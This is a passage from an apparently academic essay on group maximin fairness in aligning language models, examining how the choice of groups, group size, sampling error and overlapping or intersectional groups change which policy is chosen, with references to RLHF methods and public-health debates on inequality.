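*APPA* avoids Bradley-Terry rewards and instead scores, from 0 to 1, how closely the model's predicted distribution of survey answers matches each group's. This score has no free constant, and a group split 60/40 can get a perfect score if the model predicts that split. In tests on opinion surveys, *APPA*'s adaptive weighting improved the worst group's score by up to 28% compared with averaging the groups' scores. However, the score measures how well the model represents a group's opinions, which can differ from how useful the group finds the model. The target distributions also come from another model's predictions of each group's answers.

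Developers can also ask people for ratings on a shared scale. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) had members of small groups rate how much they agreed with statements that a language model wrote for them. Comparing these ratings assumes that "agree" means the same to everyone. The paper used predicted ratings to choose statements with either the highest average or the highest minimum. In the only comparison with a clear difference, the statements chosen for their average unexpectedly also had the higher minimum when people rated them.

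## How redrawing the groups changes the answer

Suppose everybody agrees on how well off each user is under every policy. Group maximin still doesn't determine which policy a developer should choose, because the developer also has to choose the groups. The table gives an example with four policies and four kinds of user, who differ in age and region. Each kind has the same number of users, and users of the same kind get the same utility.

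| | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Young, north | 9 | 9 | 4 | 10 |
| Young, south | 3 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Old, north | 9 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Old, south | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 |

Policy A serves the north well, B serves the young well, and C gives everybody the same mediocre service. D is excellent for young northerners and old southerners and terrible for everyone else.

If the developer groups people by age, the young average (9 + 3)/2 = 6 under A, and so do the old. Under B, the young average 9 and the old average 3. The next table gives each policy's lowest group average for four lists of groups.

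| Groups on the list | A | B | C | D | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Young, old | 6 | 3 | 4 | 5.5 | A |
| North, south | 3 | 6 | 4 | 5.5 | B |
| Young, old, north, south | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5.5 | D |
| The four combinations of age and region | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 | C |

Each policy wins under one grouping, although nobody's utility changes from row to row. Grouping by age makes A look fair because half of each age group lives in the north, so the gap between the regions disappears from both averages. D wins on the third list because each of its overlapping groups mixes people who get 10 with people who get 1.

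The developer could also merge the four combinations in less natural ways, for instance by putting young southerners in one group and everybody else in another. There are 15 possible partitions. C wins under all seven that have three or four groups. Of the eight that have one or two groups, A wins under two, B wins under two, A and B tie under three, and C and D tie under one. D never wins outright under a partition, so it does so only when groups overlap. The number of partitions grows quickly with the number of combinations. Two sexes and five age bands give ten combinations, which can be partitioned in 115,975 ways.

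### Splitting a group never raises the minimum

Policies' lowest averages follow a pattern when a developer refines a partition. Take a group $g$ of $n$ people and split it into parts $h$ and $k$, with $n_h$ and $n_k$ members. The total utility of $g$ is the sum of the totals of its parts, so

$$U_g = \frac{n_h}{n}\,U_h + \frac{n_k}{n}\,U_k .$$

The two fractions add up to 1, so $U_g$ lies between $U_h$ and $U_k$, and at least one part has an average no higher than that of $g$. When the developer replaces $g$ with its two parts, the lowest average stays the same or falls. Any refinement is a series of such splits, so refining a partition can never raise a policy's minimum.

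Dividing people into finer groups also can't raise the best available minimum, because the policy that does best under the finer partition has a minimum at least as high under the coarser one. In the example, the best available minimum is 6 when the developer groups people by age and 4 when it uses all four combinations.

The worst-served people are better off even though the lowest group average fell from 6 to 4. With age groups the developer picks A, which leaves southerners with 3, and with the four combinations the developer picks C, which gives everybody 4. The lowest average was higher with age groups because each group combined southerners with better-served people. Two companies' worst-group scores are therefore comparable only if both divide people into the same groups, and a company could improve its score by merging groups.

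Splitting a group lowers a policy's minimum only if one of the new groups gets less than the existing minimum. Dividing the young by region makes no difference under B, because young people in both regions get 9. Under A, the same split puts young southerners, who get 3, in a group of their own.

The choice of policy, unlike the minimum, can switch back and forth as groups get smaller. In the earlier example of ten chatbot users, the chosen policy is Brisk when everyone is in one group, Plain when they are split by age, and Brisk again when each person is treated separately. So a developer who keeps making the groups finer can't assume that each step brings the choice closer to that of individual maximin.

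### A choice between moral theories

Splitting and merging can go only so far. The extremes, as before, are the average rule for a single group, under which A and B tie at 6, and individual maximin for groups of one, which picks C. Write $m(\pi)$ for the utility of the worst-off person under a policy and $\bar U(\pi)$ for the average over the whole population. Since every partition refines the single group and every partition can be split into individuals, the proof above gives

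$$m(\pi)\ \le\ \min_g U_g(\pi)\ \le\ \bar U(\pi).$$

A utilitarian and somebody who cares only about the worst-off person could therefore both claim to follow group maximin. They would disagree only about how to divide people into groups, which determines whose gains can make up for whose losses. Harsanyi and Rawls disagreed about when such compensation is acceptable, and a developer who picks a partition answers that question for every pair of users. Choosing a partition means choosing a moral theory, even if it looks like a decision about which survey questions to ask.

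Rigobon describes a version of the veil of ignorance that fits the group rule. People behind it know how characteristics are distributed within each group and are uncertain only about which group they will belong to. This veil hides less than one that also hides everything else about them, and Rigobon considers individual maximin closer to Rawls's original position.

People behind this veil would also need two attitudes to risk to choose group maximin. They would have to guard against ending up in the worst-off group, as Rawls recommends, but accept an equal chance of being any member of their group, as Harsanyi does. Someone who picks A using age groups guards against being old but accepts the risk of being southern. Nothing in the formula justifies treating the two risks differently.

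### Verdicts that no partition can reverse

Some comparisons come out the same however the developer draws the lines. Suppose the worst-off person under policy X does better than the average person under policy Y, so that $m(X) > \bar U(Y)$. Applying the inequalities above to both policies gives

$$\min_g U_g(X)\ \ge\ m(X)\ >\ \bar U(Y)\ \ge\ \min_g U_g(Y).$$

X therefore wins under every partition. The condition is hard to meet, and no pair of policies in the four-policy example meets it. But a fifth policy that gave every user at least 7 would beat the other four under every partition, because none of their averages is above 6.

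This guarantee requires each person to be in exactly one group. Suppose three people get 0, 10 and 0, and the developer lists two overlapping groups, one with the first and second person and the other with the second and third. Because the person with 10 counts in both groups, each group averages 5, while the overall average is 3.3.

The choice of groups also makes no difference if every person does better under X than under Y, because every group then has a higher average under X, whether or not the groups overlap.

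It is tempting to look for a weaker condition. If X has both a higher overall average and a better-off worst person, one might expect every partition in between to prefer X too. But that isn't so. Consider four people:

| | X | Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First person | 2 | 1 |
| Second person | 2 | 9 |
| Third person | 10 | 1 |
| Fourth person | 10 | 9 |
| Overall average | 6 | 5 |
| Worst-off person | 2 | 1 |

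X is better than Y under both the average rule and individual maximin. But if the first two people form one group and the last two form another, the lowest group average is 2 under X and 5 under Y, so Y is better under group maximin. A defender of this result can't appeal to the total or to the plight of the worst-off person. They have to argue that how the first two people do as a pair matters in itself, which is plausible only if something important connects them.

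### Inequality inside a group

Because group maximin compares group averages, it also doesn't account for how utility is distributed within a group. Suppose the worst-off group has four members with utilities of 2, 5, 5 and 8, which average 5. If a policy change takes 1 from the poorest member and gives 1 to the richest, the utilities become 1, 5, 5 and 9. The average is still 5, so the rule ranks the two policies equal.

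If the richest member gains more than the poorest loses, the change counts as an improvement under the rule. Suppose the members start with 2, 5, 5 and 8. If the poorest loses 2 and the richest gains 3, they end up with 0, 5, 5 and 11, and the average rises from 5 to 5.25. In general, if the poorest member of an $n$-person group loses $a$ and the richest gains $b$, the average changes by $(b-a)/n$. Using leximin between groups doesn't prevent this, because it compares the same averages. Economists who measure inequality usually require the Pigou–Dalton principle instead, under which moving a unit from a poorer person to a richer one always makes a distribution worse.

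*Exploring Rawlsian Fairness for K-Means Clustering* (Simoes, P and MacCarthaigh, 2022) shows how easily this problem can enter a design. It applies the difference principle to clustering, a machine-learning method that sorts similar records together. The experiment used records of 267 women and 733 men from a US census dataset, treated the sexes as the two groups, and identified the less advantaged one by its average utility. A person's utility depends on how close their record is to the centre of a cluster. The algorithm moves records between clusters and considers only moves that raise the less advantaged sex's average, in this case women's. A move that leaves the worst-placed woman further from any centre can therefore count as an improvement, as long as other women's combined gains exceed her loss.

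### The same dispute in public health

Researchers who measure health have long disagreed about whether to compare groups or individuals. Economists usually use "inequality" to mean differences between individuals, as *Social justice, epidemiology and health inequalities* points out, while public health researchers in Britain use it to mean differences between social groups.

The choice of groups has reversed a conclusion about inequality in Britain. *Utility and limitations of measures of health inequities* describes the Black report, a British study which found that differences in death rates between social classes in England and Wales grew steadily from 1955 to 1972. Le Grand and Rabin instead measured how much individual lifespans varied, regardless of class, and concluded that inequality in Britain had fallen over the same period.

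Inequality between groups can grow while inequality between individuals shrinks. Suppose two manual workers die at 20 and 80 and two professionals at 30 and 80, so the classes average 50 and 55. A generation later, the manual workers die at 60 and 70 and the professionals at 70 and 80, so the averages are 65 and 75. The gap between the classes has doubled from 5 years to 10, while the gap between the shortest and longest lives has shrunk from 60 years to 20.

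Maximin doesn't depend on the gaps these figures measure, and in the example the later generation ranks higher under both group and individual maximin. But health researchers and AI developers must both decide whether to compare classes or individuals, and health researchers have debated this in more detail.

In 1999, Christopher Murray, Emmanuela Gakidou and Julio Frenk argued in *Health inequalities and social group differences* for comparing the health of individuals rather than social groups. They proposed sorting people only by their health and perhaps by where they live. They thought comparing social groups prejudges what causes ill health and hides variation within each group. They also worried that it implies caring more about a poor person's illness than a rich person's.

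Braveman, Krieger and Lynch (2000) replied in *Health inequalities and social inequalities in health* that regions are groups too, and that researchers who compare groups can also study variation within them. They argued that measuring individuals only delays sorting people into groups, because researchers who find that some people are much less healthy than others must still ask who those people are. They accepted that doctors should care equally about every patient's suffering, but thought public priorities should reflect the heavier burden on disadvantaged groups, whose needs are easy to overlook when nobody collects data on them.

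*Scoping review of the World Health Organization’s underlying equity discourses* reports that the WHO's equity initiative of 1995 to 1998 aimed to reduce disparities between groups, while its researchers from 1998 to 2003 emphasised differences between individuals.

Braveman and colleagues' point about delayed sorting applies well to chatbots. A developer can't tell what to fix from a list of the thousand worst-served users, but can after discovering that most of them write in the same dialect. Braveman and colleagues' claim that the two approaches are compatible is less helpful. A health agency can publish both kinds of figure, but a developer who maximises a minimum has to decide what to take the minimum over.

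### The case for group averages

Some differences seem unjust only because of whom they affect. The philosopher Norman Daniels gave the example of a coffee machine in a lounge. If only men may enter the lounge, women can complain of unequal access, but it is doubtful that people can complain merely because their offices are further from the machine.

In *Equality of Whom?*, Iris Marion Young (2001) developed this idea into a defence of comparing groups. She argued that the inequalities that matter most to justice are structural. They arise when people's social positions, taken together, leave them with fewer options than people in other positions. Comparing individuals one at a time can miss this, because each person's bad result may look like bad luck. When members of one group keep getting the same result, that suggests a common cause.

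*Can social groups be units of normative concern?* (Lyon, 2022) builds on Young's argument to offer a test of which groups count. Suppose that, by coincidence, people with surnames from N to Z are much poorer than people with surnames from A to M. Their poverty is bad, but nobody would campaign for justice for them as a group, because their surnames didn't cause it. Lyon argues that a group matters when membership helps cause its members' disadvantage and people could change that cause.

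Group figures can also show that a disadvantage is avoidable. A 2013 report on health in the European Union, led by the epidemiologist Michael Marmot, found that 25-year-old Estonian men with a university-level education could expect to live 17.8 years longer than those who hadn't finished secondary school. In Malta, Norway, Sweden and Italy, the gap was between 3.2 and 5.2 years. Biology can hardly explain why education matters so much more in Estonia, so it seems likely that much of the gap there is preventable. The range of individual lifespans would not show this, because some people die young in every country.

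Some harms may also fall on a group as a whole. Young's *Status Inequality and Social Groups* discusses the legal scholar Owen Fiss's view that the US Constitution's equal protection guarantee concerns practices that harm a group's status. If a chatbot regularly portrays members of a religion as violent, it may harm all of them, including those who never use it. This supports paying attention to groups, but not necessarily averaging their members' utilities, because utilities estimated from users' own choices could miss the harm.

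Utility can also be easier to estimate for groups than for individuals. A developer may have thousands of choices from each age band but only a handful from each user, too few to estimate that person's utility under every policy. Rigobon notes that individual measures of fairness can be hard to obtain and may generalise poorly to people outside the data. Lyon adds that a change in how society treats a group will affect people who are not yet born, so nobody can assess it by listing the individuals affected. A developer similarly has to choose a policy before knowing who will use the model, and can more easily predict how many southerners will use it than who they will be.

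Group measures are hard to apply across countries, however. Arcaya, Arcaya and Subramanian (2015), in *Inequalities in health*, mostly favour them but acknowledge that social groups mean different things in different countries. Caste, for instance, matters in India and Nepal but not in most of the world. Researchers must also decide whether to count Catholics and Protestants as one group or two, and Arcaya and colleagues warn that such decisions drive the interpretation of the results. A company with users in a hundred countries would have to make many such decisions before it could compute the minimum across groups.

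### The objection that only people have lives

One objection to all this is that people, not groups, have lives that go well or badly. *Inequality* (Temkin 2001) treats equality as a matter of fairness between individuals. It gives the example of a child who receives one piece of candy while another receives two. The first child will immediately call this unfair, and it makes no difference whether the two belong to different social groups.

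Nir Eyal (2018), in *Inequality in Political Philosophy and in Epidemiology*, uses this individualist view against Young, Daniels and Braveman. Eyal argues that inequality between groups is not bad in itself, though it may be bad because of its causes or effects. On this view, group inequality is still worth measuring, partly because it tends to produce extreme inequality between individuals.

Eyal thinks group comparisons leave out inequality between individuals, and a study of strokes in Corpus Christi, Texas, illustrates this. Morgenstern and colleagues (2013) found that Mexican Americans aged 60 to 74 had strokes at 1.5 times the rate of non-Hispanic white residents of the same age. That is good evidence of a shared disadvantage, but the rate would be the same whether many Mexican Americans had one stroke each or fewer had several. The study did not attempt to measure inequality between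 individuals.

The two sides disagree less than this suggests, because Lyon accepts that only individual people matter in the end and defends groups as a way to keep track of what happens to them. This defence works best when a cause affects a group's members in much the same way, since their average then describes each of them fairly well. It is weakest when members fare very differently, as the old do under policy A. Nozick's question about protecting groups instead of individuals is hardest to answer in such cases.

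Lyon's test gives a developer a principled reason to stop splitting groups before reaching individuals, but it doesn't pick out one partition. Suppose age and region cause the differences in the four-policy example, perhaps because of how each version of the model handles dialect and slang. Under A, a user's region explains who does badly, and under B their age does. Under D, neither explains anything alone, but the combination does, and Lyon allows combinations to count if they affect many people. Group maximin needs a single list of groups for comparing all four policies, so a developer applying the test has to list all four combinations. The rule then picks C, which has the lowest overall average of the four policies.

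## Small groups

Group maximin gives no weight to the size of a group, so it can favour a policy that helps a few people slightly and harms almost everyone else. Suppose that 1% of a chatbot's users get a utility of 3 under the current policy and the other 99% get 9. A new policy would raise the 1% to 3.1 and lower everyone else to 3.2. Group maximin favours the new policy because the lowest group average rises from 3 to 3.1, even though the overall average falls from 8.94 to about 3.20. Harsanyi objected to similar cases involving individuals rather than groups.

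Group size also affects how much each person counts. If one member of a worst-off group of $n$ people gains a point, the group's average rises by $1/n$, and the minimum rises with it until another group becomes the lowest. Suppose there are 100 Welsh speakers among 10,000 speakers of minority languages. If the developer lists Welsh speakers as a group and they are worst off, one Welsh speaker's gain of a point raises the minimum by 0.01. If the developer instead lists all 10,000 as a single group and that group is worst off, the same gain raises the minimum by 0.0001. Under the average rule, everyone has the same weight whichever groups the developer lists.

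When several groups are equally worst off, the maximin policy maximises a weighted average of their utilities, and each member's share is the group's weight divided by its size. In the example of the friendly and curt responses, the weights were 3/8 for group F and 5/8 for group C. If F had 9,900 members and C had 100, each member of C would count 165 times as much as each member of F. Ramesh and colleagues' training method corrects for group size, which has the same effect.

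### Should the numbers count?

Defenders of the rule can reply that small groups do badly under averaging because they are small. Moving 1% of users from 0 to 10 on a 10-point scale raises the overall average by only 0.1. A loss of slightly more than 0.1 points for each of the other users cancels that gain, so the average rule would leave the 1% at 0 to spare everyone else a barely noticeable loss. Using a single reward model makes this disadvantage worse, because the model's error for a group grows as the group's share of the data shrinks. A small language community also can't expect to win next time, because the majority will outvote it on every question about its language.

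One objection is that the people in the large group have claims too. Philosophers have argued about this since 1977, when John Taurek denied that we must save five strangers rather than one. The philosopher Sanders describes Taurek's view as saying that we should toss a coin to give everyone an equal chance of living, even if the choice is between one person and ten billion. Group maximin also leads to a coin toss if the one person forms one group and the others form another. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, and we save the one person with probability $p$, the group averages are $p$ and $1-p$. The minimum is therefore highest at $p = \tfrac12$, however many people are in the second group.

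Taurek's main reason was that different people's losses do not add up, because nobody suffers the total. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replied that fifty headaches involve more suffering than one, whether one person has them all or fifty people have one each. A supporter of group maximin can't easily side with Taurek, because the rule adds up people's utilities within each group. They would have to explain why losses add up among 10,000 members of a group but not between groups. *Don't Count on Taurek* argues that ignoring numbers leads to inconsistent choices. This criticism applies less to group maximin, which ranks policies consistently as long as the list of groups stays fixed.

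Parfit also suggests that we may favor helping one person who faces a great harm over many who face much smaller ones because that person would otherwise end up worst off, which is maximin reasoning. To test this, he asks whether we should save one person with arthritis from going blind rather than any number of blind people from getting arthritis. Anyone we don't help ends up with both conditions, so the one person would be no worse off than the others, and it is much harder to believe that the numbers don't matter. On this view, the 1% in the earlier example do have a special claim because they are far behind everyone else under the current policy, but it is doubtful that this claim should outweigh any loss to the other 99%, however large.

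*How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014) defends a position in between. Many people would save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death, but would save one person from death rather than spare any number of people a very minor harm. Voorhoeve's principle, Aggregate Relevant Claims, is meant to explain both judgements. As *On Limited Aggregation* sets it out, a person's claim to help is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they would be without it. A claim counts only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest competing claim, and we should satisfy the greatest sum of the claims that count. Mann (2026) defends a view of this kind, on which, for example, no number of mild headaches can outweigh a premature death.

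The principle distinguishes between two policies that group maximin and the average rule each treat alike:

| | 1% of users | 99% of users | Overall average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current policy | 3 | 9 | 8.94 |
| First new policy | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.20 |
| Second new policy | 6 | 8.9 | 8.87 |

Group maximin ranks both new policies above the current one, and the average rule ranks neither above it. Under the first new policy, each person in the large group loses 5.8 points and ends up nearly as badly off as the small group, whose members gain 0.1. Each person in the large group therefore has a stronger claim than each person in the small group, and we can reject the policy without adding claims together. Under the second, each person in the small group starts badly off and gains 3 points, while everyone else starts well off and loses 0.1. If a loss of 0.1 is too slight to count against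 a gain of 3, Voorhoeve's principle favours the small group however few members it has.

This supports the most persuasive part of the defence of small groups, without letting a tiny gain to them justify a huge loss to others. But to use it, a developer would have to decide how close in strength two claims must be and know how much individual people gain or lose.

### Coming last by chance

So far the group averages have been exact, but a developer has to estimate them from a sample. The typical error in an average, called its standard error, is

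$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of individual utilities and $n$ is now the number of people sampled. If $s$ is 2, the standard error is 0.02 for a group of 10,000, 0.1 for a group of 400 and 0.5 for a group of 16.

Taking the minimum makes estimation errors more serious, because the lowest estimate is often low partly by chance. Suppose 20 groups are equally well off and each estimate has a standard error of 0.1. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest estimate will on average be about 0.19 below the true value. The shortfall is about 0.12 with five groups and about 0.25 with 100. A longer list of groups therefore makes a policy look worse even when the extra groups are no worse off than the others.

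Sampling error can change which policy a developer picks. Suppose one policy gives all 20 groups a score of 5, while another gives one group 4.9 and the other 19 groups 9. Group maximin should favour the first. But the lowest estimate averages about 4.81 under the first policy, where chance can make any of the 20 estimates too low, and 4.9 under the second, where only one group is near the bottom, so the second policy will usually look better.

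When groups differ in size, the smallest ones tend to have the most extreme estimates. Suppose 20 groups are equally well off, and the estimates for 19 of them have a standard error of 0.02, while the estimate for the last, much smaller group has one of 0.5. The small group will have the lowest estimate about 47% of the time, instead of the 5% expected if all groups were the same size. It will have the highest estimate just as often. A developer who trusts these estimates will usually either give the small group priority it doesn't need or wrongly conclude that it is the best served.

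Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi (2026), in *Beyond "Biased or Not"*, simulated how misleading results from a small group can be. They gave a classifier the same 10% error rate for everybody in a dataset of 1,000 people, then compared the false positive rate in a group of ten with the rate in the rest. This rate is the share of people without some outcome whom the classifier wrongly predicts to have it. Only about seven of the ten lacked the outcome, so one mistake among them moved the group's rate by about 14 percentage points. In the middle 90% of runs, the gap between the two rates ranged from 11.5 points in the small group's favour to 18.8 points against it. Choi and colleagues warn that if a minority looks well served by luck, trying to correct the apparent bias against the majority could introduce a real bias against the minority.

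Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found that the usual measures of the gap between groups all overstate it. In one simulation, they gave a model a true accuracy of 80% for each of 100 groups of 50 people. The lowest measured accuracy among the groups would average around 65%. They also trained a model to predict which people in a US census dataset had high incomes. The ordinary method indicated clear differences between racial groups, and between age groups, in the share of high earners the model identified. After they corrected for sampling error, the data were compatible with no difference.

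### Corrections and their costs

Small groups can also look better off than they are when a developer measures them on the training data. A model can memorise a small group's few examples and still do badly on new ones. Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied this problem with group distributionally robust optimisation, the machine-learning name for minimising the largest group loss. In one experiment, a model classified birds in photographs as waterbirds or landbirds. The smallest group, waterbirds pictured on land, had only 56 of the 4,795 training examples. Even with a strong penalty against memorising, the model's accuracy on this group was 15.4 points lower on test photographs than on training photographs, compared with 1.0 point lower for the largest group.

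Their remedy is to minimise the largest value of

$$L_g + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}},$$

where $L_g$ is the group's training loss, $n_g$ is its number of examples and $C$ is a constant that the developer tunes. With $C = 2$, the correction adds about 0.27 to the loss of a group of 56 and 0.03 to that of a group of 3,600, so training concentrates more on the small group. On the bird photographs, this raised accuracy for the worst group from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On a set of celebrity photographs, the worst group gained only 1.1 points. Setting $C$ to 4 in the bird test overcompensated, improving results for the small groups at the expense of the large ones.

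This correction suits training losses, which are too low for small groups. If a developer applied it to estimates from fresh data, small groups would rank even lower, and chance already puts them at the bottom too often.

For fresh data, a natural remedy is pooling, which moves uncertain estimates towards the overall average. A standard version takes a weighted average of the group's own figure and the overall one, with weight

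$$\lambda_g = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \text{SE}_g^2}$$

on the group's own figure, where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the groups' true averages. A developer can estimate $\tau^2$ with a formula that Lum and colleagues borrow from older statistics: take the variance of the estimated averages and subtract the average squared standard error. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.3, the overall average is 7, and two groups each have an estimated average of 5. If one has a standard error of 0.02, its pooled estimate is 5.01. If the other has a standard error of 0.5, its pooled estimate is 6.47. The small group no longer comes last by chance, but if its members really are at 5, the developer will probably overlook them.

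Setting a minimum group size is simpler and harsher. To keep the standard error at 0.1 or less when $s$ is 2, a developer would have to leave out every group with fewer than 400 people in the sample. In the census data that Lum and colleagues used to test their model, this would remove the category for American Indians and Eskimos, with about 130 people, and people over 85, with about 15. Lum and colleagues warn that such cut-offs may further marginalise already marginalised people. The effect is severe under group maximin, because excluded groups can't count as the worst-off. Choi and colleagues note that some studies use a minimum group size of ten, which excludes fewer people but hardly reduces the noise.

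Collecting more data avoids these compromises but is expensive, since halving the standard error takes four times as many people. Choi and colleagues point out that it can also mean more surveillance of marginalised communities, some of which distrust institutions because of past abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. A group may also have too few members to provide a large enough sample.

A developer with a limited budget should measure how well every small group is served to some basic level of precision before concentrating on the group that looks worst served. If a group came last by bad luck, collecting more data on it will usually correct the mistake. But a small group that looks well served only by good luck will get no extra data if the developer starts with the group at the bottom, so that mistake will persist.

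### SharedRep-RLHF

Mukherjee and colleagues pool data more selectively. MaxMin-RLHF fits each group's reward model to that group's choices alone, although groups often share some preferences. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the MaxMin-RLHF film-review experiment with unequal groups, the minority had to supply about 20% of the data before its results came close to the majority's.

Their alternative, SharedRep-RLHF, starts with a list of numbers $\phi(x,y)$ that a language model computes to describe a response. The reward for group $g$ is

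$$r_g(x,y) = \phi(x,y)^{\top} B\, w_g.$$

The matrix $B$ turns the long list into a few shared features, which might correspond to qualities such as brevity or correctness. The weights $w_g$ represent how much the group cares about each feature. Training fits $B$ to everybody's choices and $w_g$ to the group's own. If $\phi$ contains 768 numbers, as in the smallest GPT-2 model, a separate linear reward model has to learn 768 values from the minority's choices. A model with two shared features has to learn only two weights from those choices.

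Mukherjee and colleagues prove an error bound that shrinks with the square root of the whole dataset's size rather than the group's. If a minority supplies 1% of the choices, that would cut its error roughly tenfold, other things being equal. But the bound is too optimistic for very small groups. If a group supplied no choices, nobody could estimate its weights, however many choices other people made.

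Tests of the method used simulated groups. In the film-review test, the majority wanted short reviews, and the minority gave 70% of its weight to positive sentiment and 30% to brevity. In a test on school maths problems, both groups gave 20% of their weight to correct answers. The majority gave the rest to brevity, and the minority gave it to step-by-step explanations that use guiding questions. The table shows the minority's average score. Models trained on the groups' true rewards, instead of estimated ones, scored about 0.81 on film reviews and 0.41 on maths.

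| Minority's share of data | Films, MaxMin-RLHF | Films, SharedRep-RLHF | Maths, MaxMin-RLHF | Maths, SharedRep-RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing features helps most when the minority supplies the least data, as expected from the theory. In the maths test, though, MaxMin-RLHF does better once the minority's share reaches 15%. Its score is lower at 5% than at 1%, which suggests that results vary a lot between training runs.

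Mukherjee and colleagues report that in the film test with a 1% minority, the majority scored 0.45 under MaxMin-RLHF and 0.69 under SharedRep-RLHF, although it supplied 99% of the data in both cases. MaxMin-RLHF probably did worse because maximin training directs many of its updates at whichever group seems worst off. If that group's reward model is inaccurate, those updates can make the language model worse for everyone.

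These tests suit the method because the two groups always share a preference, for brevity in one case and correctness in the other. The method would probably work less well for a minority with a need that nobody else has. For example, blind users may need answers that a screen reader can read aloud, and shared features learned mostly from sighted people's choices might not capture this need.

In a third test, on chatbot conversations, the worse-off group was the majority, not the minority as usual. With a 1% minority, SharedRep-RLHF raised the minority's average score from −0.04 to 0.02 but lowered the majority's from −0.12 to −0.33, which is a worse result under group maximin. The majority did slightly better on another measure, how often the model's answers beat those of a model trained on the true rewards, which rose from 41% to 43%.

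### Disappearing into "other"

A developer worried about noisy estimates may merge small groups into a category called "other", which can hide a badly served group. Suppose the developer sorts users by first language and lists English, Spanish, Hindi and "other". The last category contains 950 speakers of Dutch and Swedish, who get 8, and 50 speakers of Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, who get 1. The category's average is 7.65. If Hindi speakers average 6.5 and English and Spanish speakers do better, "other" isn't the worst-off group.

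Raising the Tigrinya speakers from 1 to 6 would lift the average for "other" to 7.9 but leave the lowest group average at 6.5, so group maximin gives the developer no reason to do it. If "other" were the worst-off group, a policy that took the Tigrinya speakers from 1 to 0 could count as an improvement, as long as the Dutch and Swedish speakers gained more in total than the Tigrinya speakers lost. If the Tigrinya speakers had their own group, the lowest group average would be 1, and helping them would come before everything else.

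Merging groups with similar needs would be better. Tigrinya speakers have more in common with speakers of Amharic, which uses the same script and is also much rarer than English in training text. An average for these two groups would describe each of them better than an average that includes Swedes. The choices of only 50 people may not show which groups are similar, but a developer can also ask users or have fluent speakers check the chatbot's answers in each language.

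## Overlapping groups and intersections

Grouping people only by language ignores other attributes, such as a Tigrinya speaker's age and gender. A developer can account for several attributes in two ways. One is to list the groups for each attribute separately, so that a 70-year-old woman counts once among women and again among people over 60. Group maximin then takes the minimum over all these overlapping groups. The other is to list every combination, such as women over 60, so that each person belongs to exactly one intersectional group.

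Listing the combinations is stricter than listing only single-attribute groups. As with any split, if every combination averages at least 4, every single-attribute group does too. *Fairness with Overlapping Groups* (Yang, Cisse and Koyejo, 2020) proves a general version of this for many common fairness measures and shows that the reverse doesn't hold.

### Fairness gerrymandering

Policy D wins in the four-policy example when the developer lists the young, the old, the north and the south as the groups. All four groups average 5.5, although young southerners and old northerners get only 1.

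The four averages say very little about the combinations. Suppose each average is 5.5, the four combinations are equal in size, and young northerners get $a$. The other utilities then follow:

| | North | South | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Young | $a$ | $11-a$ | 5.5 |
| Old | $11-a$ | $a$ | 5.5 |
| Average | 5.5 | 5.5 | |

Any value of $a$ from 1 to 10 fits. Policy D has $a = 10$, while $a = 5.5$ would give everybody 5.5. Group maximin over the single-attribute groups ranks these two policies equal, and so does leximin, because it compares the same four averages.

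Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour a party. Their example is a classifier that accepts all black men and white women and rejects all black women and white men. If the four combinations are equally common, it accepts half of each race and half of each sex, so it looks fair on either attribute alone. They point out that this can happen without anyone intending it. An algorithm checked only on single-attribute averages is not penalised for it.

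They tested a remedy on data about 1,994 US communities, training a model to predict which ones were in the top 30% for violent crime. They chose 18 protected attributes, mostly about racial make-up, and considered every group definable by a cut-off on a weighted sum of these attributes. One algorithm fitted the model while another searched for the group the model treated most unfairly. They measured unfairness as the gap between the group's false positive rate and the overall rate, multiplied by the group's share of the data. The resulting models ranged from 12% error with an unfairness of 0.025 to 21% error with no unfairness. For a group with a tenth of the data, 0.025 means a gap of 25 percentage points. Always predicting low crime would be wrong 30% of the time, so eliminating the unfairness halved the model's advantage over that guess.

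A follow-up study, *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018), tested whether fairness on single attributes also produces fairness for subgroups. On three of four datasets, models trained for single-attribute fairness were much less fair to subgroups than models trained for subgroup fairness. On the fourth, a dataset of law students taking the bar exam, the two methods were about equal. On the crime dataset, training for subgroup fairness cut unfairness from 0.026 to less than 0.005 but raised error from 12% to 16%.

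All of these results come from the training data, and the aim was to equalise error rates, not to raise the lowest utility. They are good evidence that single-attribute figures often miss badly treated subgroups, but they don't show how often group maximin would choose a policy like D.

### Counting people twice

Adding a group to the list can lower a policy's minimum or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. Listing the same group twice makes no difference, whereas a rule that averaged the group averages would give that group double weight. If the list already includes every combination of attributes, adding the single-attribute groups changes nothing, because none of them can have a lower average than the worst combination.

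Overlap does break the rule that the lowest group average can't exceed the population average. In the earlier example, three people get 0, 10 and 0, and the groups contain the first two people and the last two. The average of the two group averages is

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{u_1+u_2}{2}+\frac12\cdot\frac{u_2+u_3}{2}=\frac{u_1}{4}+\frac{u_2}{2}+\frac{u_3}{4},$$

so the second person counts twice as much as either of the others. More generally, when group maximin acts like a weighted average with weight $w_g$ on group $g$, person $i$ has a weight of

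$$\sum_{g\,\ni\, i}\frac{w_g}{|g|},$$

where the sum runs over every group the person belongs to.

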